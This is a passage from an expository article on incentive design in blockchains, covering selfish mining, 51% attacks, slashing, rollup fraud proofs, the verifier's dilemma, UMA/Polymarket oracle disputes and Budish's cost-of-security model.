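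Their repair makes the end unpredictable. In a simplified version for three people, each tosses a coin and is supposed to send a share only on heads, and then all reveal their coins. If somebody tossed heads and stayed silent, the others stop for good. If the coins merely fell badly, the dealer issues new shares and they try again. A player who cheats after tossing heads gets the secret alone only if both of the others also tossed heads, which has a probability of 1/4. Otherwise, the others notice and nobody ever learns it. Cheating does not pay as long as

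¼ *U*(only the cheat learns) + ¾ *U*(nobody learns) < *U*(everyone learns).

This version has a flaw. If exactly two coins land heads, the player who tossed tails receives two shares, recovers the secret and has no reason to continue. In the full protocol, the players first exchange scrambled bits that tell them only whether the number of heads is odd. They send shares only if it is, so either all three send or just one does. If heads has probability α, a player who is due to send and stays silent succeeds with probability α²/(α² + (1 − α)²), and the protocol takes 5/α³ rounds on average. Counting shared knowledge of the secret as worth 1 and ignorance as worth 0, the tradeoff is:

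| Chance of heads (α) | Chance that cheating succeeds | Cheating pays if sole knowledge is worth more than | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 40 |
| 1/4 | 1/10 | 10 | 320 |
| 1/10 | 1/82 | 82 | 5,000 |

To choose α, the designer has to know roughly how much a participant values being the only one to learn the secret. Messages also have to arrive on time. Halpern and Teague also proved that no version works for two people who each hold one of two necessary shares, even with unlimited rounds. Their position is close to that of the two strangers with a file before they had deposits.

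The repaired protocol is also vulnerable to collusion between two players. When only one player broadcasts a share, the other two are supposed to learn nothing, because each is still missing one. But if they secretly combine their own shares with the broadcast one, they have all three. So although the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, it is not 2-resilient.

### Selfish mining

*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a minority pool of Bitcoin miners can earn more than its share of the rewards by breaking the rules. This "selfish" pool keeps new blocks secret so that honest miners waste effort on a branch that will lose. For several years before that, people who studied Bitcoin believed that honest mining was the best strategy for any minority, so a pool with 30% of the computing power could earn no more than 30% of the rewards.

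When the pool finds a block, it does not announce it, and its members start work on the next one. What the pool does next depends on its lead over the public chain:

- **One block ahead.** If honest miners find a block, the pool immediately publishes its own, which creates two branches of equal length. The pool's members extend their own branch. A fraction γ of the honest computing power also does so, because the pool's block reached it first, and the rest extends the honest block. The next block decides the race.
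- **Two blocks ahead.** If honest miners find a block, the pool publishes both of its blocks. Its branch is now longer by one, so everyone adopts it and the honest block earns nothing.
- **Further ahead.** The pool publishes one block for each block that honest miners find, until its lead shrinks to one and it wins in the same way.

If the honest miners get ahead, the pool abandons its branch and starts again from the public chain. The pool risks losing a block only when it holds exactly one in secret.

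Both sides waste work, but above a certain size the pool wastes proportionally less. Bitcoin's software then makes mining easier to restore the ten-minute average, so in the long run a miner's income depends on its share of the blocks that survive. For a pool with a fraction *q* of the computing power, Eyal and Sirer calculate this share as

*R* = [*q*(1 − *q*)²(4*q* + γ(1 − 2*q*)) − *q*³] / [1 − *q*(1 + (2 − *q*)*q*)].

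Selfish mining pays when *R* is greater than *q*. After cancelling common factors, that condition becomes 4*q* + γ(1 − 2*q*) > 1 + *q*, or

*q* > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

If the pool loses every race in which honest miners have a choice, γ is 0 and the threshold is 1/3. If half the honest computing power joins the pool's branch, γ is 1/2 and the threshold is (1/2)/2, or 1/4. If all of it does, the threshold is zero. The formula for *R* gives these shares of the rewards:

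| Pool's share of computing power | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

Eyal and Sirer thought γ could be close to 1 in practice. Bitcoin's rules required miners to keep the first of two competing blocks they received, and a pool could fill the network with fake participants that relayed its blocks and ignored everyone else's. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners instead choose at random between branches of equal length, which would set γ to 1/2. That would not have made the attack unprofitable in 2013, because some pools already had more than a quarter of the computing power.

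### The dispute over whether it mattered

Eyal and Sirer also predicted that rational miners would keep joining a selfish pool until it had a majority and controlled the currency, because each member earns more as the pool grows. Sirer announced the result in Hacking Distributed's *Bitcoin Is Broken* (2013) and said on Twitter that it was a good time to sell bitcoins, according to Communications of the ACM's *The Rewards of Selfish Mining*. The two had not warned Bitcoin's developers beforehand, partly because they feared that a developer might leak the attack to miners. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin mining network vulnerability 'not a big deal'* reported a dismissive reply from Gavin Andresen, the lead developer, and noted that a similar attack had circulated since 2010.

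Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputed the prediction that the selfish pool would grow in CITP's *Bitcoin isn't so broken after all*. He argued that a "fair-weather" miner, who works for the pool while it is ahead and for the public chain otherwise, would do better than loyal members, so the pool would fall apart. Readers objected that pools make their members submit near-solutions as proof of work, which would expose a deserter. Felten replied that a member could collect the pool's pay while the pool was ahead and mine alone when it was not. The exchange did not settle whether a coalition would hold together, and Felten's argument does not apply to a single owner with more than a third of the computing power.

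In CITP's *Game Theory and Bitcoin* (2013), Felten also objected to the claim that selfish mining "dominates" honest mining. Rock beats scissors but does not dominate it, because scissors does better against paper. Eyal and Sirer replied in Hacking Distributed's *response to feedback on selfish mining* (2013) that they had used the word only in a blog post, with just two strategies in mind. Felten was right about the word, but Eyal and Sirer needed only the weaker claim that honest mining is not a Nash equilibrium when γ is high, which one profitable deviation is enough to prove. They added that *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, an earlier paper by Kroll, Davey and Felten, had found honest mining to be an equilibrium because its model left out block withholding.

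*Why the Cornell paper on Bitcoin mining is important*, by Miller, was the most balanced assessment at the time. Miller accepted that a pool with more than a third of the computing power could almost certainly earn more than its share, but left open the threshold for smaller pools and whether coalitions would form. A reader pointed out in a comment that Eyal and Sirer had calculated revenue but not costs. Withholding blocks cannot increase the number a pool finds, so until the software lowers the difficulty, a selfish pool earns at best what it would have earned honestly, and usually less. The reader also asked why nobody had looked for traces of selfish mining in the chain's history.

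The mathematics has held up, but the predicted collapse of Bitcoin has not happened. One reason may be that miners can punish a pool in ways the model leaves out. Andresen promised to tell people to leave any large pool that tried the strategy, and a pool whose members leave soon falls below the threshold. Miners who own bitcoins and specialised machines would also lose money if an attack damaged confidence in the currency. These restraints are weaker for a pool with other sources of income, such as Qubic, which used selfish mining against the cryptocurrency Monero in 2025.

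### More than one equilibrium

Even where honest mining is an equilibrium, it may be one of many. Suppose a block earns its miner a reward only if it ends up on the branch that most other miners extend. If everyone else follows the longest valid chain, a miner does best to follow it too. But if everyone else refuses to build on blocks that contain payments from a blacklisted address, a miner does best to refuse as well. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, even though the second censors payments from that address.

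Kroll and colleagues describe Bitcoin as a game in which players must agree on both the rules and the state of the ledger. Felten, a coauthor, later confirmed that they did not regard honest mining as the only equilibrium, but as a focal point, an outcome people choose because they expect others to choose it. A proof that honesty is a Nash equilibrium therefore shows only that honesty will last if everyone already expects it, not that people will come to expect it or return to it after their expectations are disturbed. An attacker can also try to move everyone from one equilibrium to another, as in the "P + epsilon" attack, where a briber promises voters a payment that never falls due if they all accept.

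Some of Eyal and Sirer's critics thought repetition would favour honesty. An economist commenting on Miller's post complained that Eyal and Sirer had treated mining as a game played once, although miners keep their machines for months and can retaliate against cheats. Under the folk theorem, players who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including universal honest mining, by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. But the same threats can sustain a cartel, and the economist compared mining to nuclear weapons, where peace and war are both equilibria. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish, and a selfish pool can easily publish its blocks under new addresses.

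### Moves that the model leaves out

An equilibrium proof covers only the moves its author included. The proof for the file sale left out accepting a bad delivery, and Kroll and colleagues left out withholding a block. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025) discusses a recent example from Ethereum. Under Ethereum's current fee rule, the protocol sets a base fee for including a transaction and destroys the money. The block producer receives none of it and so, leaving aside optional tips, cannot profit by inventing bids or leaving out real ones. Earlier analysis had concluded that both users and block producers do best by following the rule.

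But a block producer can announce that it will exclude anyone who does not privately pay it an extra $5. If even one user pays, the producer gains. The threat is believable because excluding a user costs the producer nothing when the protocol destroys the fee. The threat should work less well on users who can wait for the next producer. Ganesh and colleagues had already proved that no fee rule can at once be simple for users, simple for producers, and safe from both such outside pressure and collusion between producers and users.

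Rational protocol design, which Garay and colleagues introduced in 2013, models security as a game between a designer, who publishes a protocol, and an attacker, who reads it and then chooses any strategy that a computer could carry out in a reasonable time. The analyst doesn't have to list the attacker's moves. The analyst compares the protocol with an ideal ledger that never contradicts a confirmed record, and assigns a sum of money to each event that matters to the attacker, such as winning a block or rewriting the record. The protocol is secure if no attack earns noticeably more than the attacker could have earned with the ideal ledger. Because the attacker can use any feasible strategy, the conclusions depend heavily on those sums.

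*A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks* (Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, 2021) found that an earlier version of the model wrongly predicted that nobody would carry out a majority attack. That version counted block rewards minus the cost of mining. Adding a payment for a successful double-spend did not change the prediction as long as ordinary mining was profitable. The model set no fixed limit on how long a miner could work, so for any attack, an honest miner could earn at least as much by mining for longer. For example, if an attack brings in $1 million and honest mining earns $10,000 a day, an honest miner who works for 100 days longer earns as much as the attacker. Including the price of mining machines made no difference either. If the payment for an attack had been made practically infinite, the model would have predicted attacks on every blockchain.

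Badertscher and colleagues solved this by letting block rewards lose value over time until mining no longer covers its costs, a condition they call "limited horizons". In the example, if mining stops being profitable after 60 days, honest mining brings in at most $600,000 and the attack pays better. They tested the revised model with figures for Ethereum Classic, a smaller relative of Ethereum that suffered three majority attacks in August 2020, and found that attacking was the better strategy when the payoff from double-spending was high. For an attacker who planned to stay for one week, renting computing power could be profitable, but buying machines was not. Over 40 weeks, buying was far more profitable. These results support the model only modestly, because the researchers had changed it so that it would predict such attacks, and because someone still has to estimate what a double-spend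 is worth.

The revised model also suggests a defence. An attacker with a limited horizon will spend only so much on computing power, which limits how many blocks it can replace. Merchants who wait for more blocks than that are safe, even if the attacker has a majority and uses an unknown method. Nakamoto had calculated that no wait is long enough against a majority, but that calculation put no limit on the attacker's spending. The necessary wait depends on how much the attacker could gain in total. A merchant selling a $50 item cannot judge this from that sale alone, because the same attack can reverse payments to many merchants at once.

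## Detecting cheating: proofs, checkers and votes about facts

A selfish mining pool never has to sign a false statement. It only announces its blocks late, and other miners cannot distinguish a block that the pool held back from one that the network delayed. Even if miners had deposits, a program would have no grounds for confiscating the pool's. Whether the first premise holds, that cheating leaves evidence, depends on the kind of cheating:

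| Misconduct | Evidence | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing two conflicting votes | The two signatures | Any program |
| Withholding a message | None that identifies the culprit | Nobody for certain |
| Reporting a false result of a computation | The program and its inputs | Anyone who runs it again |
| Misreporting an event in the world | News reports, documents, witnesses | People, who may disagree |

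### Two signatures or a missing message

Equivocation, which means signing two conflicting statements, is the easiest offence to prove. If a validator signs votes for two competing blocks, anyone who holds both votes can submit them to the ledger, where software checks the signatures against the validator's public key. The software needs no witness and does not have to know when either vote arrived. The evidence does not expire, so if a validator shows a different vote to each half of a divided network, the offence can still be proved after the halves reconnect. However, the signatures prove only that someone used the same key to sign both votes. An operator who starts a backup machine without switching off the first one produces the same evidence as an attacker.

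A missing vote is much harder to judge. The validator may never have sent it, the network may have lost it, or the validators who assemble blocks may have received it and left it out. The ledger looks the same in each case. The validator cannot prove that it sent the vote, and the others cannot prove that they never received it.

Designers respond by penalising the missing message without deciding who caused it. The contract in the file sale did this when it kept both sides' money after the buyer fell silent. On Ethereum, a validator whose vote is missing pays a small fine, roughly equal to what a punctual vote would have earned. The protocol also scales everyone's voting rewards by the share of stake that voted, so validators who ignore others' messages reduce their own income.

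These fines are too small to help if a large part of the network disappears. Ethereum needs votes from two thirds of the stake to make a block final. If it goes without a final block for more than four epochs, which are periods of 6.4 minutes, it begins an "inactivity leak" that drains the stake of absent validators faster and faster. After *n* epochs, an absent validator has a fraction of about

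*e*^(−*n*²/2²⁵)

of its stake left. It loses about 0.15% in the first day, 7% by the end of a week and a quarter after two weeks. Suppose 40% of the stake goes offline. The remaining 60% cannot finalise anything at first, but once the absent 40 has shrunk to 30, the active validators hold 60 out of 90, which is two thirds, and the ledger works again.

The leak restores liveness at some risk to fairness and safety. If the validators with 60% were ignoring honest messages from the other 40%, the honest validators would lose their stake. If a network failure split the validators into equal halves for more than three weeks, each half's copy of the ledger would drain the other half's stake. Both halves would then finalise blocks, leaving two contradictory records even though no validator had signed both. The leak first started in May 2023, when overloaded software took many honest validators offline,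 and it ended within about an hour.

### Disputing a computation

Exposing a false computation is easy but requires repeating it. Traditionally, every Ethereum validator has executed every transaction, which makes the network slow. A rollup is a separate system that executes transactions and reports the results to Ethereum. In an optimistic rollup, an operator puts down a deposit and posts a claim about everyone's balances after a batch of transactions. Ethereum does not check the claim. If nobody objects within a fixed period, the claim stands and people can withdraw money based on it.

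When somebody objects, rerunning the whole batch on Ethereum would be too expensive, so a contract makes the two sides narrow their disagreement. Suppose the computation has 1,024 steps, and both sides accept the same starting balances but claim different results. The operator publishes a hash of the state after step 512. If the challenger agrees with it, the error must be in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds they are left with a single step where they agree on the starting state but not the result. The contract executes that step and confiscates the loser's deposit. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so even a trillion steps need only about 40. The honest side always wins because it can compute the true state at every point, while the liar's version must contain at least one incorrect step.

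A party that stops responding also loses, since otherwise a liar could stall forever. But the contract cannot tell a challenger who has given up from one whose messages somebody is blocking, so it has to allow a long time for responses. Arbitrum One, a large optimistic rollup, opened its disputes to everyone in February 2025. Posting a claim then required a deposit of 3,600 ether, worth about $10 million, and a challenger had to post a rival claim with an equal deposit, though several people could pool their money. An unchallenged claim became final after about 6.4 days, and a dispute could roughly double the wait.

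### The verifier's dilemma

The dispute game ensures that a challenger who is right will win, but not that anyone will challenge. Checking costs money, which is wasted if the operator is honest. But if nobody checks, the operator has no reason not to cheat. *opML* (2024), a design for running machine-learning models under optimistic rules, calls this the verifier's dilemma and proves that the game has no equilibrium in which each side always picks the same action, so both have to randomise.

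The probabilities follow from a short calculation. Let the operator gain *G* from a false claim that stands and lose the deposit *D* for one that a checker catches. Checking costs *c*, and catching a false claim earns a reward *R*. Suppose the checker checks with probability *y*. Cheating then brings the operator

(1 − *y*)*G* − *yD*

on average, and honesty brings nothing extra. If cheating paid better, the operator would always cheat, and the checker would always check. If it paid worse, the operator would never cheat, and the checker would stop. In equilibrium the two must be equal, so

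*y* = *G*/(*G* + *D*).

Now suppose the operator cheats with probability *x*. Checking earns *xR* − *c*, and not checking earns nothing. The checker is willing to randomise only if these are equal too, so

*x* = *c*/*R*.

The deposit does not appear in the cheating rate. A larger deposit makes cheating more dangerous for a given amount of checking, but checkers respond by checking less, until cheating is exactly as attractive as before. With a gain of $20,000 and a checking cost of $10, the results are:

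| Deposit | Reward for catching a cheat | Claims checked | Claims that are false | Claims that are false and stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | 16.7% | 1% | 0.83% |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 2.0% | 1% | 0.98% |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | 16.7% | 0.1% | 0.083% |

Multiplying the deposit by ten slightly increases successful fraud, but multiplying the reward by ten cuts it by nine tenths. The earlier inequality *pD* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G* treated *p*, the probability of a penalty, as fixed. Here *p* depends on whether someone chooses to check, and it falls until the inequality only just holds. If the reward is smaller than the cost of checking, nobody checks and the operator always cheats.

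A checker who would lose *L* if a false claim went through has more reason to check, and the cheating rate becomes *c*/(*R* + *L*), the form given in *opML*. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models a checker who posts a deposit as well. With no deposit or a very small one, the checker in this model almost never pays to investigate and prefers to act at random and accept the occasional penalty.

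A 1% rate of cheating might be tolerable where each fraud is minor. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) points out that in a rollup a successful attack is very unlikely but the damage is huge. If an operator posted a claim every hour under the terms in the table's first row, a fraud would succeed about once every five days. To reduce that to once in ten years, the reward would have to be around $850,000. The reward can come from the cheat's own deposit, in which case a larger deposit reduces cheating because it raises *R*. But the rules cannot hand over the whole deposit, because a cheat who sees a challenge coming could use a second account to challenge first and collect the reward. If the rules destroy half the deposit, a caught cheat loses at least that half, and the deposit has to be about $1.7 million to cover the reward.

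The model probably overstates the cheating rate in existing rollups. Known companies post most of the claims and would lose their business if they cheated. Exchanges and other firms that already run a copy of the rollup for their own purposes can check claims at almost no extra cost, which brings *c*, and therefore the cheating rate, close to zero. A new system with anonymous operators and few users lacks both protections.

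### More checkers do not mean more checking

Recruiting more checkers may not make detection more likely, because they can leave the work to one another. Suppose ten people can check each claim, and those who catch a false one split the $1,000 reward equally. The operator's calculation has not changed, so the probability that at least one person checks is still 16.7%, and each of the ten checks only 1.8% of claims. Because a successful checker sometimes has to share the reward, checking is worthwhile only if the operator cheats slightly more often, so the rate of cheating rises from 1% of claims to 1.08%.

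One remedy is to plant errors. Truebit, a 2017 design for outsourced computation, sometimes instructs the operator to submit a wrong answer, without penalty, and pays whoever finds it. If the reward is $1,000 and checking a claim costs $10, planting errors in slightly more than 1% of claims makes checking worthwhile even if the operator never cheats. The operator has no reason to cheat if someone checks every claim. The rewards cost at least $10 per claim on average, as much as paying someone to check each one. The operator must also keep the planted errors secret, since a friend who knew of one could collect the reward without checking anything.

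A system can also pay checkers openly and test whether they did the job. Checkers could copy the operator's answer, so the test requires a number that depends on both details of the computation and the checker's private key. Only someone who has done the work can produce this number, and one checker's number is useless to another. Testing a few randomly chosen checkers each time and fining those who fail can keep all of them working, at a small fraction of the cost of testing everyone.

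Checkers who notice fraud may still keep quiet if the cheat pays them to. Mouallem and Eyal (2026), in *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains*, calculate how expensive a group's silence can be. Suppose each of *n* checkers loses a penalty λ for failing to raise a necessary alarm, and those who raise it share a fixed reward *r*. An attacker can silence one checker with a payment of *r* + λ, and so all of them with

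*n*(*r* + λ).

The better rule gives the penalties of the silent checkers to those who speak up. A lone whistleblower among *n* then collects *n* − 1 penalties, so every checker has a large reward to turn down, and the cost of silencing them all rises to

λ*n*(*n* − 1).

With ten checkers, a penalty of $10,000 and a reward of $5,000, the cost is $900,000 instead of $150,000. This requires the checkers to decide simultaneously, without seeing who else has raised the alarm. If they take turns, which requires less of the network, the cost is half as much. Mouallem and Eyal prove that with fixed penalties and a fixed budget, no protocol can do better than growth with the square of *n*. Their model assumes that checkers watch everything all the time, so it does not cover the expense of monitoring. If nobody raises the alarm, the contract cannot detect that there was anything to report, so nobody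 pays a penalty.

### Proofs that make checking unnecessary

A validity proof removes the need for a checker. The operator attaches a short cryptographic proof that the new balances follow from the old ones and the listed transactions. A contract can verify the proof in a tiny fraction of the time the computation took, and it rejects any claim without one. If the proof software has no errors, the contract will not accept a false claim, so nobody has to be deterred from making one, and users do not have to wait a week for objections.

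A proof may still fail to arrive. Ethereum's developers hope to have validators verify such proofs instead of executing every transaction, and Bahrani and colleagues ask how the network should then buy them from specialists it cannot identify or trust. Asking every specialist is safe, but the network then pays for the same work many times. If half the specialists in a large pool are honest and the rest will refuse to deliver in order to do harm, asking 20 at random leaves less than one chance in a million that no proof arrives. Each extra request halves that risk, so asking 40 reduces it to less than one in a trillion. In general, the cost of the best arrangement grows with the ratio of all specialists to honest ones, multiplied by the logarithm of the damage that a missing proof would do.

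Bahrani and colleagues recommend choosing one specialist at random who must deliver a proof, and asking each member of a backup group with some probability. In their model, this costs at most the price of one proof more than the best possible scheme. Deposits can reduce the cost considerably in some cases. They are useful here because specialists are assigned by name, so it is clear who was responsible for a missing proof, even though nobody can tell why it is missing.

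### Voting on what happened

No program can recompute whether a president signed an agreement, so a contract that depends on such a fact needs an oracle, which reports facts about the outside world to a blockchain. When the fact is a price or a sports result, the oracle can copy it from a few agreed data feeds. When somebody has to read documents and interpret a rule, designers who want to avoid a trusted judge usually ask people to vote, and reward those who agree with the majority.

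Suppose each voter gains $10 for voting with the majority and loses $10 for voting against it. A voter who expects everyone else to report the truth does best to report it too. Designers hope the truth will serve as a focal point, since strangers who cannot talk to one another have no other obvious answer to settle on. But the payment depends only on agreeing with the majority. A voter who is certain that the answer is "No", but thinks there is a 60% chance that the majority will say "Yes", can expect to gain $2 by voting "Yes" and to lose $2 by voting "No". Everyone voting for a falsehood is therefore also an equilibrium. Voters who disagree with the majority are penalized even if they told the truth, and a dishonest majority profits from the honest minority.

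In most systems, voters submit a scrambled vote and reveal it only after voting has closed, so that nobody can copy early votes. Voters can still announce their votes elsewhere. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, notes that people may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders have visibly backed a wrong answer.

Appeals make it harder to capture a vote. Kleros, a token-based court on Ethereum, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and those who stake more are more likely to be drawn. A case usually starts with three jurors, and successive appeals raise the number to 7, 15 and then 31, at the appellant's expense. If an attacker controls 30% of the stake and everybody else votes truthfully, the attacker has a 22% chance of winning a majority on a three-member panel, 13% on a seven-member panel and 5% on a fifteen-member panel. Most cases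 end without an appeal, so the expense of a large panel seldom arises. Appeals would instead help an attacker who held more than half the stake.

Augur, a prediction market that opened in 2018, raises the deposits instead of the number of jurors. To overturn the current answer, challengers must stake enough of Augur's token on their own answer that it has two thirds of all staked tokens behind it. If the first answer has 100 tokens behind it, the first challenge requires 200, and the next ones require 300, 600 and 1,200. The losing side always has one third of the total, and most of that goes to the winners, who earn 40% on their stake. Someone confident of the truth can therefore expect a good return for defending it, while a liar needs more and more money to continue.

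If a challenge grows to 2.5% of all the tokens, Augur splits into separate versions, one for each possible answer, and holders must permanently move their tokens to one of them. No vote decides which version is right. The designers expect traders to prefer the one that records events truthfully, which would leave tokens in the others worthless. Such a split is a form of social recovery. It disrupts every other market on the system, so it is more useful as a threat than as a routine procedure. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, object that a fall in the token's price is not a reliable deterrent, because its size is unrelated to how much someone could gain by corrupting a particular market. It also does not compensate the traders who lost money.

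### Disputed votes on Polymarket

The largest test of majority voting so far is Polymarket, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Polymarket leaves contested outcomes on its international exchange to holders of a separate token, UMA. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. The answer stands unless someone posts an equal bond to dispute it during a challenge window, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives as two hours to two days. According to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026), the first dispute only restarts the process with a new proposal, and a later one can send the question to UMA's token holders. Their vote takes two to four days, and an answer needs 65% to pass.

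Few questions get that far. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. According to Webull, Polymarket told the Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote. Most votes are also about something simple. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. Another 25% ended in "Yes", 19% in "No" and 2% in "unknown".

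Only the few remaining votes attracted attention. Liu and colleagues describe one from March 2025, on whether Ukraine and the United States would reach a minerals deal before April. The market's trading volume was about $7 million. There was no such agreement yet, as anyone could check, but somebody proposed "Yes", somebody else disputed it, and the UMA vote confirmed "Yes". Press reports at the time said that one holder had cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket called the vote unprecedented but did not refund the losers.

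Later disputes have mostly turned on the meaning of words. A market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit drew $237 million in trading in 2025 and ended in a quarrel over whether what he wore was a suit. UMA's voters decided that it was not. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran went into dispute after the two countries announced an interim agreement. The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, as Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported. (These sums count every trade, so the amount that depended on the answer was smaller.)

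In the same month, traders disputed a market's outcome even though nobody disagreed about the facts. Strategy, a large bitcoin holder, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. A Polymarket market on whether it would sell any by 31 May had more than $60 million in volume. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) describes a trader who had bet $19,610 on "Yes" and stood to receive about $200,000. Polymarket cannot overrule a UMA vote, but it published a notice telling voters that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The ruling was "No", and traders sued. In July, Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation.

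Disputes have become more common as Polymarket has grown. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, says that UMA's voters settled 230 contracts in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in volume, up from 79 six months earlier. On 6 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that two "Yes" proposals had been challenged in a market about activity in wallets that a data company attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto.

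### Who votes, and with what at stake

Majority voting is supposed to work because many strangers cannot easily coordinate on a lie, but UMA has few voters. *SoK* found in 2025 that the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest held more than 65%, enough to pass any answer. The Bloomberg investigation found that nine wallets had cast about half of all votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. One person can own several wallets, so the number of people may be even smaller.

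Many voters also bet on the questions they decide. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one in five disputes. Barron's (2026) found a much higher share in a random sample of 50 markets that went to a UMA vote over four months. Some voters had live bets in 36 of them (72%), and those voters always voted in line with their bets. The two analyses may have covered different periods and counted differently, and Barron's looked only at questions that reached a vote.

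The perfect match between bets and votes does not prove that the bets caused the votes, because someone who sincerely believes that the answer is "No" will bet on "No" and then vote for it. Separating the two explanations would require cases in which voters had bet on a clearly wrong answer, and in most of the disputed markets no answer was clearly wrong. The match does show that UMA's voters are not the disinterested strangers that the theory assumes. Voters can also reveal their secret ballots. Barron's describes a market on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in which prices seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" on Discord, a chat service.

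UMA's defenders say that voters with a stake in the outcome are better than ignorant ones. A voter known as Scout, whom a UMA voting group expelled over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to betting on disputes he helped to decide. He told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout is partly right, because research takes time and a person with a small stake and no bet has little reason to do any. This is the verifier's dilemma again. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets are "generally treated with suspicion", but this does not reduce their voting power.

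Liu and colleagues calculated what it would cost to pay voters for research. They assumed that checking one question costs a voter $0.20 on average with AI assistance, or $4 for about twenty minutes of human work. In 99% of the markets that could be secured, a reward of at most about $20 per question with AI assistance, or $480 for human work, would attract enough stake. A single forfeited $750 bond would cover either. They assumed that everyone who takes the money does the research rather than copying somebody else's answer. They also excluded 24 of 3,029 markets because the possible gain from a false verdict was too large for all of UMA's staked tokens to secure.

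Even when voters are well paid, no one checks their verdict. In UMA's system, the winning answer is correct by definition, so the rules can penalise a dissenting minority but never a corrupt majority. Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but let anyone who posts a bond have the verdict reviewed. The reviewer could confiscate the stake of those who had voted for a false answer and use it to compensate the victims, but could not reverse the payout. This would suit the minerals market, where the evidence was public and supported one answer. But the scheme still relies on a trusted party, though only in exceptional cases. Liu and colleagues also accept that it doesn't cover questions with no single correct answer, because there is then no false vote to punish.

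Other exchanges avoid votes by token holders. Kalshi, Polymarket's American rival, decides disputes itself under rules that it files with a federal regulator. Hyperliquid, which opened its own event markets in May 2026, has its validators settle each one automatically from a news or data source named in advance. That works when the source is enough to settle the question, but a report of Strategy's sale on 1 June would not have settled whether a sale made in May that nobody could confirm until June counted as a "Yes". Polymarket's main protection against such cases is clearer wording. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that question creators had published on the blockchain. Most of those that could be matched to a request for an answer came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer, by which time people had often already placed their bets.

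## How much must be at risk

In a vote like UMA's, anyone can compare the tokens at stake with a rough estimate of what a false verdict would be worth. Bitcoin's miners put down no deposit, so what an attacker would lose is less obvious. Budish answers this with three equations, which imply that a system like Bitcoin can deter large thefts only if its users continuously pay very large sums.

### Three equations

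Suppose that miners run *N* units of computing power, and that running one unit for as long as it takes to find a block costs *c*, including electricity and the rental cost of the machine. Whoever finds the block receives a reward *B* in new coins and fees. If *B* is greater than *Nc*, mining is profitable and more people join. If it is smaller, some leave. With free entry, the amount of computing power settles where

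*Nc* = *B*.

An outsider who wants a majority has to bring *A* times as much computing power as the honest miners, with *A* greater than 1, and keep it running for the time it takes to find *t* blocks. The attack costs *AtNc*, so it does not pay if

*AtNc* > *G*,

where *G* is the gain from cheating. Replacing *Nc* with *B* gives the third equation:

*B* > *G*/(*At*).

The reward for every block therefore has to exceed a fixed fraction of what an attacker could steal. Cheaper electricity or better machines do not change this, because miners add machines until they are again spending the whole reward. If an attacker could steal 1,000 times as much, the system has to pay miners 1,000 times as much. With encryption, by contrast, a slightly longer key takes very little extra computation and makes a code vastly harder to break.

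Users have to keep paying because computing power deters an attacker only while it is running. Money that miners spent last month does not protect a payment made today, and an attacker can choose when to attack. A company's reputation, by contrast, survives a week without advertising. Miners also have no surplus income to lose, because free entry removes it.

### What it would cost

To estimate *A* and *t*, Budish considers an attacker who pays banks or exchanges over six blocks, then waits another six, a common waiting period for Bitcoin, for the last of them to hand over the goods. Meanwhile the attacker secretly builds a chain without those payments. Attacking with a bare majority of the computing power is expensive because the attacker takes so long to get ahead. With 51.2%, the attack lasts more than nine hours on average and costs as much as mining 59 blocks. The cheapest choice is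 about 59%, or *A* = 1.43. The attack then takes 14 blocks on average and costs 1.43 × 14, or about 20 blocks' worth of mining. The reward for each block must therefore be at least 5% of what the attacker could steal.

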